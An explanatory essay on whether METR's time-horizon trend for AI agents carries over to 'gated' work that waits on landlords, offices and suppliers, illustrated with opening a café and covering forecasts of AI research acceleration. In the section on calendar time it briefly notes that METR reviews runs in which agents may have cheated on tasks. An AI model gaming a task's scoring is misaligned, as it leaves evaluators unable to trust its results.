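# Forecasting autonomous AI on tasks that wait for institutions and other people

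## What a time horizon measures and where waiting comes in

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools such as a web browser, code editor or email account to pursue a goal over many steps. Forecasts of how much agents will soon do on their own are based largely on one measurement, the time horizon, which the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) calculates from software tasks. In those tasks, the agent has everything it needs at the start and never waits for anyone.

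Plenty of other work involves a lot of waiting. Someone opening a café can draw up kitchen plans in a day and a half, but the builder cannot start until the health department has read them. The table below lists seven such waits. Its hours and weeks are invented round numbers, and real ones differ widely from city to city.

| What the café needs | Who has to act | Work beforehand | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
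| Signed lease | Landlord | 10 hours | 3 weeks |
| Approved kitchen plans | Health department | 12 hours | 6 weeks |
| Building permit | Building department | 8 hours | 8 weeks |
| Espresso machine | Supplier | 3 hours | 5 weeks |
| Finished interior | Builder | 6 hours | 4 weeks |
| Passed final inspection | Health inspector | 3 hours | 2 weeks |
| Accepted job offer | Barista | 3 hours | 1 week |

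Each row is a *gate*, a point where the task stops until an outside person or body provides an approval, signature, delivery or reply. A *gated task* has at least one gate. The landlord, the health department and the others are *counterparties*, the outside people, firms or offices whose agreement or action the task needs. A *self-contained task* has no gates, because whoever sets it supplies all the materials and the scoring at the start.

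*Working time* is the time somebody spends doing the task, excluding waits. For the café, it is 45 hours. A *wait* is the time between a request and the outside response. *Calendar time*, also called wall-clock time, is the total time from start to finish, including waits. The café's waits would take 29 weeks if they ran one after another, but in practice they would overlap considerably, since the supplier can ship the espresso machine while the city reads the plans.

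Suppose the owner hands the whole job to an agent. The agent would work in *bursts*, which are runs of actions between two waits. For example, it fills in the permit forms, sends them off and stops. The owner becomes the *overseer*, the person or team responsible for the agent and able to stop or correct it. The health department is a counterparty, so it can reject the plans but cannot switch off the agent that sent them. A wait may give the owner an *intervention point*, a moment with enough time, information and authority to change what the agent does next. It may not provide one if, for instance, the owner never learns that the forms were sent.

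Products that could at least begin such a job are already on the market. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). An agent that emails a supplier for a quote has reached a gate, so agents on the market can already encounter gated tasks.

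### How METR builds a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method.

The study began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and thirty hours. One of these is fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person about nine minutes. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task.

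METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to finish as fast as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no usable time.

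Agents attempted the same tasks about eight times each. Every run counted as a success or a failure. If a task was scored on a continuous scale, the researchers set the pass mark at human-level performance.

The last step joins the two sets of results. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

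Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and *β* are estimated from the agent's record of successes and failures. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *σ*(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86, using natural logarithms. Its predicted chance of success is 50% on a two-hour task, 64% on a one-hour task, and 23% on an eight-hour task. For an 80% chance, the task must be 24 minutes long, a fifth of the horizon. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Anyone planning to leave an agent alone with something important would care more about the 80% horizon, and about reliability levels well above 80%, which the researchers could not measure with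 confidence from so few tasks.

The 50% also averages over quite different kinds of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a failed attempt is often a sign that the agent cannot do that task, and trying again will not help much.

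METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other, as when a programmer debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The café would meet this requirement fairly well, since the plans have to fit the premises in the lease and the espresso machine has to fit the plans.

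How long a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Outside that range, the assumption held reasonably well. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

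The measure also depends a lot on whose time is counted. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on pieces of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents performed as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little or no background in the project.

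### The trend, from 2019 to November 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. When METR first published the trend in March 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes (later estimates are 56 and 60 minutes). Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled every 207 days over those six years, or roughly every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

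In January 2026 METR revised the task set to include 228 tasks, 31 of them estimated to take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about seven months. For models released since 2023, however, it was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set, and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days. METR acknowledged that some of the apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. People had been timed completing only five of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

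The table gives some of the revised figures. The last row is METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
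| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because the set had few tasks left that the best models could not do. By May 2026 METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours on this task set was unreliable.

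Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after seeing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts much too conservative, though she said she did not take that estimate literally.

METR's November 2026 update uses new and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with a little over three when it doubles every seven months. The 27 hours is close to Cotra's original 24, but the comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between. The update also includes some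 open-ended work, on which models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but an error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the human times are all too long or all too short, every model's horizon shifts together and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time could still be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which has not been tested.

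### Three clocks

METR says explicitly that a "27-hour time horizon" does not mean an agent can work by itself for 27 hours. Three different lengths of time are involved, and the calculation uses only one of them.

The first is human working time, the time a skilled person needs for the task. This is *t* in the formula, and the horizon *h* is in the same unit.

The second clock is the agent's running time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go, where a person would build it up by trial and error. An agent that worked five times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary so much with which company hosts the model and how the agent is set up.

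The third is calendar time, which can be much longer than the second. When METR tests a model, it does about a thousand runs, which in theory should all finish within about a day. In practice the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks down, tasks need repair, and people review the runs in which the agent may have cheated.

A speed-up measured in working hours does not automatically convert into calendar time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active human time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 in hours of human work. How much sooner a project would finish also depends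 on what else it has to wait for.

The café is likewise a 45-hour task in METR's unit because it takes 45 hours of work, and it would still be one if the health department answered in six days instead of six weeks. The building permit alone is an eight-hour task, even though the answer takes eight weeks. Time horizons don't include waits like these because METR's timed tasks contain none.

Forecasts can mislead on this point when they switch from hours to months. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon, with a central estimate of mid-2029. Extrapolating from the November figures, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, gives about September 2027. In both cases "one month" means 167 hours, roughly what one person works in a month. A one-month task contains nearly four times as much work as the café, even though the café could easily keep its owner waiting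 for half a year.

The measurements do not show whether a long horizon on self-contained tasks also tells us anything about gated ones. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) observes that most of the months-long tasks people do require collaboration, while its own tasks are all self-contained. It asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole project with no feedback. METR says "there is no right answer", since none of its tasks involved back-and-forth with a human.

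## The case that software trends carry over to gated work

The case for carrying software trends over to gated work is that waiting adds calendar time to a task but doesn't make it harder. An agent that can fill in the forms for a fast office can also do so for a slow one. On this view, getting the café's building permit belongs with other eight-hour tasks, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon should usually succeed.

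Agents also lose less by waiting than people do. Kwa and colleagues priced an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour and found that more than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have. At that rate, the café's 45 hours of work would cost about $6,500 for a person and less than $650 for an agent, if café work is as cheap for agents as software work. The owner could then have the agent do work that might turn out to be unnecessary. While the health department reads the kitchen plans, the agent could draft the building permit application, write the job advert, and prepare a second set of plans in case the department rejects the first. It could check the city's website every morning for months. A company opening a hundred cafés could run a hundred copies of the agent, and an able agent might skip some gates by finding premises that already have an approved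 kitchen.

How much sooner the café would open depends on which waits overlap and how often offices reject applications. The agent would still succeed if the café opened late, and so far nothing in the job requires a skill that the agent lacks.

The weak point in this case is that getting through a gate can be difficult as well as slow. The landlord may prefer another tenant, or the health department may object to something not listed on its forms. The case therefore needs evidence on how agents handle work that is messier than a benchmark, and METR has collected some.

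### Messy tasks and tidy tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors, features that tend to make real work harder than benchmark tasks and that they expected to trouble AI agents.

| Factor | What it means |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task comes from real work, and nobody has simplified it |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something scarce, such as a fixed number of guesses |
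| Hard to reset | The agent cannot easily get back to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | Things that matter change even if the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own action caused an effect |
| No fully automatic scoring | A person has to judge at least part of the result |
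| Unstated purpose | Meeting the written conditions is not enough, because the result also has to be useful |
| Unstated scoring | The agent does not know exactly what counts, so the best course is unclear |
| Exploitable weakness | An opponent takes advantage of poor play |
| No answer checker | The agent has no ready-made way to test its answer along the way |
| Real-time coordination | The agent has to keep up with other agents or services, or run several live processes at once |
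| Self-modification | The agent has to change its own code or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

Two contractors and a researcher marked which of 16 factors were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

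Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. On HCAST, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But agents improved about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

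Some of the factors resemble gates. An owner who signs a lease on premises where the city forbids cooking has made an irreversible mistake. Resubmissions are a limited resource if the city allows only two. Rents and rules can change while the agent waits, and the agent has no answer checker for a building permit.

The list has no factor for other features of gates, such as a long delay between an action and its result, having to resume a job after six weeks, or a counterparty's freedom to reject good work. Real-time coordination is close to the opposite of a gate, since it rewards fast reactions. The tasks were all self-contained, so they could not have shown the effects of these missing features by accident.

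The café would also fall outside the range METR measured. By a rough count, it has at least nine of the 16 factors: it comes from real life, is hard to reset, allows irreversible mistakes, changes over time, needs human judgment, has unstated purposes and criteria, lacks an answer checker and requires the agent to seek information. Extending METR's line from 3.2 factors to nine would lower the success rate by 47 percentage points. This is only an extrapolation, and METR chose factors it expected to be hard for the models of the time, so later models may have less difficulty with them.

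It is also hard to guess which complications will trouble an agent. In one experiment, METR changed a task about finding a fact in a folder of documents by giving the files meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. It had been searching for the exact name given in the original question, which did not match the name in the file, and it stopped doing so once that name was removed.

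More recent results on judgment are less encouraging. For METR's November 2026 update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, links the gap to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, because this method is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm. Success is slow to confirm in gated work such as applying for a permit that takes eight weeks.

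### A fixed lag or a slower trend

The equal rates of improvement matter more to this case than the lower success rates. Suppose agents have a horizon on gated work that is *k* times shorter than on software, and both horizons double every *D* months. Gated work then trails software by

$$\text{lag} = D \cdot \log_2 k$$

Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, it reaches one month of work 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon adds only 0.6 years to that, while doubling the doubling time adds 4.8 years. So if the growth rate carries over to gated work, a forecaster can badly misjudge how good agents are at it today and still get the date roughly right.

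METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, tested whether the software trend carries over to other kinds of work. METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. Time horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. For example, a 50-fold gap with a four-month doubling time gives a lag of 23 months.

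Self-driving was the exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. At that rate, a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years to close. It was also the only one of these domains in which METR used real-world results instead of a benchmark. One slow domain does not prove that AI progress on real-world work is generally slow, and errors in driving have worse consequences than errors in paperwork. Still, driving resembles gated work more than the other domains do in that the surroundings change while the software is working.

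METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but it was cautious about this finding. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and some had only an overall score for each model. They also mostly left out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmarks tend to be easier than real work, and METR did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. AI progress on gated work would lag by months or a few years if the gap is a constant factor, but could lag much longer if the growth rates differ.

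### Do long projects break down into short ones?

METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra made an argument in March 2026 that would put a project like opening a café within reach of an agent with a 27-hour horizon, even if the café takes half a year to open. The argument appears in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

She argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and can't usefully be split among several people, because each step depends on the one before. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, although its parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project often benefits from a written plan and separate pieces, and projects that take years of labour nearly always have milestones and teams. Few tasks therefore require a year of work that is as hard to divide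 as the hour spent debugging a test.

If this is right, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some would divide up the project, others would do the pieces, and all of them would keep records so that no single agent had to remember everything. People find that much documentation tedious and expensive, but agents can produce it cheaply and without tiring of it.

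Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Even on carefully tracked projects, people benefit from an overall understanding that never gets written down. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. She also reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may measure difficulty better than one person's working time. The two are about the same up to roughly 20 hours, but could diverge quickly beyond that. Her argument is about software, and she guessed in the same post that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was 27 hours, though on harder tasks.

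AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* makes a similar argument, with an example that includes gated work. The group, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, describes how Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook in stages, by programming the website, raising capital and hiring employees. The last two stages involve gates because investors and applicants have to agree. The group expects horizons to grow faster and faster as AIs learn the general skills of planning and combining smaller tasks. But it used the trend only to forecast coding and acknowledged that the trend might not apply to anything else.

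Gated work may be easier to divide than software, because counterparties have already divided it. Each of the café's seven pieces takes three to 12 hours. At each gate, somebody has to put the necessary information into a form, drawing or contract, which leaves the kind of record that Cotra's agents would need.

The agent still has to succeed at each short piece in turn. If the 27-hour horizon and the curve from the previous section, with a *β* of 0.86, both apply to the café, the agent has a 67% chance of success on the kitchen plans, the longest piece, and 87% on each of the three shortest. If the pieces are independent and it gets one attempt at each, it has an 18% chance of completing all seven, compared with the 39% that the same curve gives for a single 45-hour task. If a counterparty catches every error and allows one more independent attempt at each failed piece, the chance of completing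 all seven rises to 68%.

The decomposition argument is much stronger if gates catch mistakes and the agent can correct them. This is possible when a health department sends back plans with a list of faults, but not when a landlord stops replying. Second attempts are also rarely independent of first ones, although a list of faults should help.

In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the weakness was in a skill that Cotra's managing agents would need, because dividing up a project includes choosing what to aim for.

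### Why AI research could speed up first

People who extrapolate software trends usually expect AI research to accelerate before most other work. A company that wants to try a new training method already has the code, staff and computers, needs no permit, and can often score the result automatically. New data centres need permits and deliveries, but a better algorithm gets more out of the computers a company already owns. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and horizons have now reached that length.

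The strongest evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The staff would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3, and they guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

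The main published measurement is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Outsiders cannot check much of the rest. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further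 acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This redaction is unfortunate for forecasts of gated work, because a list of what still slows AI research would show whether it waits on outside parties.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. Capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more computing power for training. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Progress on algorithms in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Her simple model weights the two equally:

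$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of around ten. Anthropic's staff informally put theirs at about 12. Cotra did not see the unredacted report and calls her figure very uncertain.

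The calculation also shows how much one slow input can limit the gain from speeding up the others. Making researchers ten times faster only doubled the rate of progress, even in a field where they rarely need an outsider's permission. In gated work, the slow input would be the counterparty's time.

The assessment had a large effect on forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. They all now think that AI will probably reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that level, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see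 a 35–65% chance that before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

Their methods give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods extrapolate from Anthropic's own data or from METR's assessment of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The authors published quickly and warn of possible errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

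These forecasts also rely less on time horizons than the group's earlier ones did. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called METR's coding trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said the method had "huge weaknesses". The three forecasters did not know what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

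### The premise that gated work adds

An AI that outperformed top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably write an excellent permit application. But the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and a café can open only after other people have acted too. Extending the forecast to gated work therefore also assumes that success at a gate depends mainly on the quality of what the agent submits, and that this quality improves at roughly the same rate as performance on software tasks.

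The premise is plausible for some gates. If a health department publishes its requirements and approves every plan that meets them, an agent that gets better at technical drawing and reading regulations will have fewer plans rejected. The premise is more doubtful for landlords. A landlord with three good applicants for one lease turns down two of them, however well their agents write. If all three use the same agent, a better version of it doesn't raise their average chance of getting the lease.

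The Anthropic assessment cannot settle whether software trends carry over to gated work, because it measures progress on well-specified tasks in a field with few gates. The messiness results and the comparison across domains come closer, but they don't include counterparties who can refuse. Even if the premise holds, it is about whether the agent succeeds, not how soon. A perfect application still has to wait in an eight-week queue, which is one reason Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect human and organisational change to determine the pace more than capability does.

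A direct test would give successive models pairs of tasks with the same paperwork. A program would score one task in each pair, and a real office would decide the other. If success rose equally fast on both, gated work would lag behind software by a fixed amount of time.

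## The case that institutions set the pace

Proponents of the rival view agree that AI models are improving quickly, but expect AI to change the world only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. On this view, forecasts of when agents will open cafés should rely less on time horizons and more on how quickly landlords, builders and health departments act.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known statement of this view, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expected AI's transformative effects to take decades. This was their median outcome, but they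 gave no probabilities, so it is harder to check than the forecasts in the previous section.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several steps that forecasts often combine. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is the development of products that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use one of those products, and *diffusion* is the spread of adoption. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens as law firms adopt the tool.

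Invention needs researchers and computing power, which an AI company can buy, and knowledge about the world, which is sometimes harder to get. A program can learn a board game by playing against itself millions of times, but nobody has a simulator that shows how a particular health department will react to a particular kitchen. An AI company has to learn that by dealing with real departments, and it can learn only as fast as they reply.

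Innovation is slow when a product has to be reliable. Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, and warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Few people would pay for a permit service whose agent completes only half of its applications correctly. Because mistakes could kill people, developers of self-driving cars also had to start with small numbers of cars, which slowed learning.

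Diffusion was the slow step in the essay's main historical example, the electrification of factories. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor gained factory owners little. The large gains came when owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. These gains did not show up in productivity statistics until about 40 years after the first central power station.

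Organisations also have good reasons to adopt some products slowly. The essay gives the example of a program made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already knew about. After that experience, it would be sensible for a hospital to test the next program for longer.

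The comparison with factories is only partly convincing, because Meta's Muse reached ten million accounts in a month and a half, far faster than electric motors spread. But a Muse account changes only how a café owner works. The health department, the landlord and the builder would also have to change how they work, and the owner can't make them do it.

### Transformative AI and slow organisations

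By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think slow human and organisational change will hold back the transformation more than any lack of capability.

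They chart the main views of AI on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capability growth. Other people take only the bottlenecks seriously, treat today's professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them. STABL intends to take both seriously.

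Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds new drugs much faster. They go on to ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing some of the testing, and how regulators could work differently. They also criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

This case does not defend slow institutions, which complicates the forecast a little. If STABL and others find ways to speed up drug trials, they will weaken the bottleneck that their forecast relies on.

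Kapoor and colleagues also question how much the capability measurements show. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In the first results from CRUX, their programme of open-ended tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents had written. This doubt about capability is separate from the claim about institutions, since agents could get much better at open-ended work while institutions stayed slow.

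### Would better AI do away with bureaucracy?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue against the kind of expectation that a sufficiently capable AI might replace the permit office instead of waiting for its decision. According to the paper's subtitle, artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI about as capable as people, does not promise "truly post-human bureaucracy".

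Farrell and Shalizi think it is a category error to see large models as precursors to self-motivated agents. They group the models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as *social technologies*, systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for advice has an indirect relationship with the people who wrote its training text. They draw heavily on Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who also studied how organisations cope with the limits on what anyone can know and work out.

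A reconstruction of their argument about bureaucracy, in Simon's terms, might have four premises:

1. Nobody can know or work out enough to treat every case individually, so offices sort cases into categories and handle each category by a fixed procedure.
2. AI has limits too, even if they are much wider. It also lets everyone outside the office do more, which gives the office a more complicated world to deal with.
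3. Bureaucracies settle conflicts between people who want different things, and greater intelligence does not determine whose interests should win.
4. AI enters an office through the rules, jobs and relationships that are already there, so its effects depend on them.

If all four are true, AI will change how bureaucracies work without removing the need for them.

The third premise is the most convincing for gated work. An AI might predict exactly how much noise the café will make on a Saturday night, but somebody still has to decide how much noise the neighbours should put up with. The second premise is more doubtful, because an office's ability to handle complicated cases could grow faster than the complications. Farrell and Shalizi also write that language models produce texts that "loosely approximate human reasoning", which understates what models can do when they complete 27-hour software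 tasks. But the third and fourth premises would still hold if models became much more capable.

A larger problem is that the argument is about whether bureaucracy will survive, and a bureaucracy could survive and still be fast. Suppose a health department used software to approve standard kitchens in ten minutes and sent only the unusual ones to an official. It would still be a bureaucracy, with categories, procedures and the power to refuse. The argument is a good reason to expect that some tasks will still need official approval, but only a weak reason to expect long waits for it. Farrell and Shalizi don't claim to forecast the waits, and they call the consequences of AI impossible to predict.

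### Capacity, purpose and bargaining

How long a gate stays slow depends a lot on why it is slow now. It may lack *capacity*, with too few officials, builders or machines for the work. The delay may serve a *purpose*, as notice periods, safety trials and public consultations do. Or it may be part of *bargaining*, if a counterparty gains by making the other side wait.

More capable AI could shorten or lengthen capacity waits. A department with 400 applications waiting and enough staff to decide 50 a week has an eight-week wait. If AI helps the staff decide 100 a week while 50 arrive, they clear the backlog in eight weeks. If AI instead helps applicants file 60 a week while the staff still decide 50, the backlog reaches 800 after 40 weeks and the wait doubles to 16. Equally good models could produce either result, depending on whether the office or the applicants use them more.

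Some capacity is physical, and better paperwork does little to increase it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Similarly, the café's builder still has to lay the floor, even with perfect drawings.

A purposeful delay is different because somebody chose its length. Suppose the café also wants to sell wine, and the city makes it display a notice for 30 days so that neighbours can object. Even if an agent writes the application flawlessly and an official needs only ten minutes to process it, the café still waits 30 days. AI could help neighbours understand the plans sooner, which might persuade the city to shorten the period. It could also lead to many more proposals in the neighbourhood, which would be an argument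 for lengthening it.

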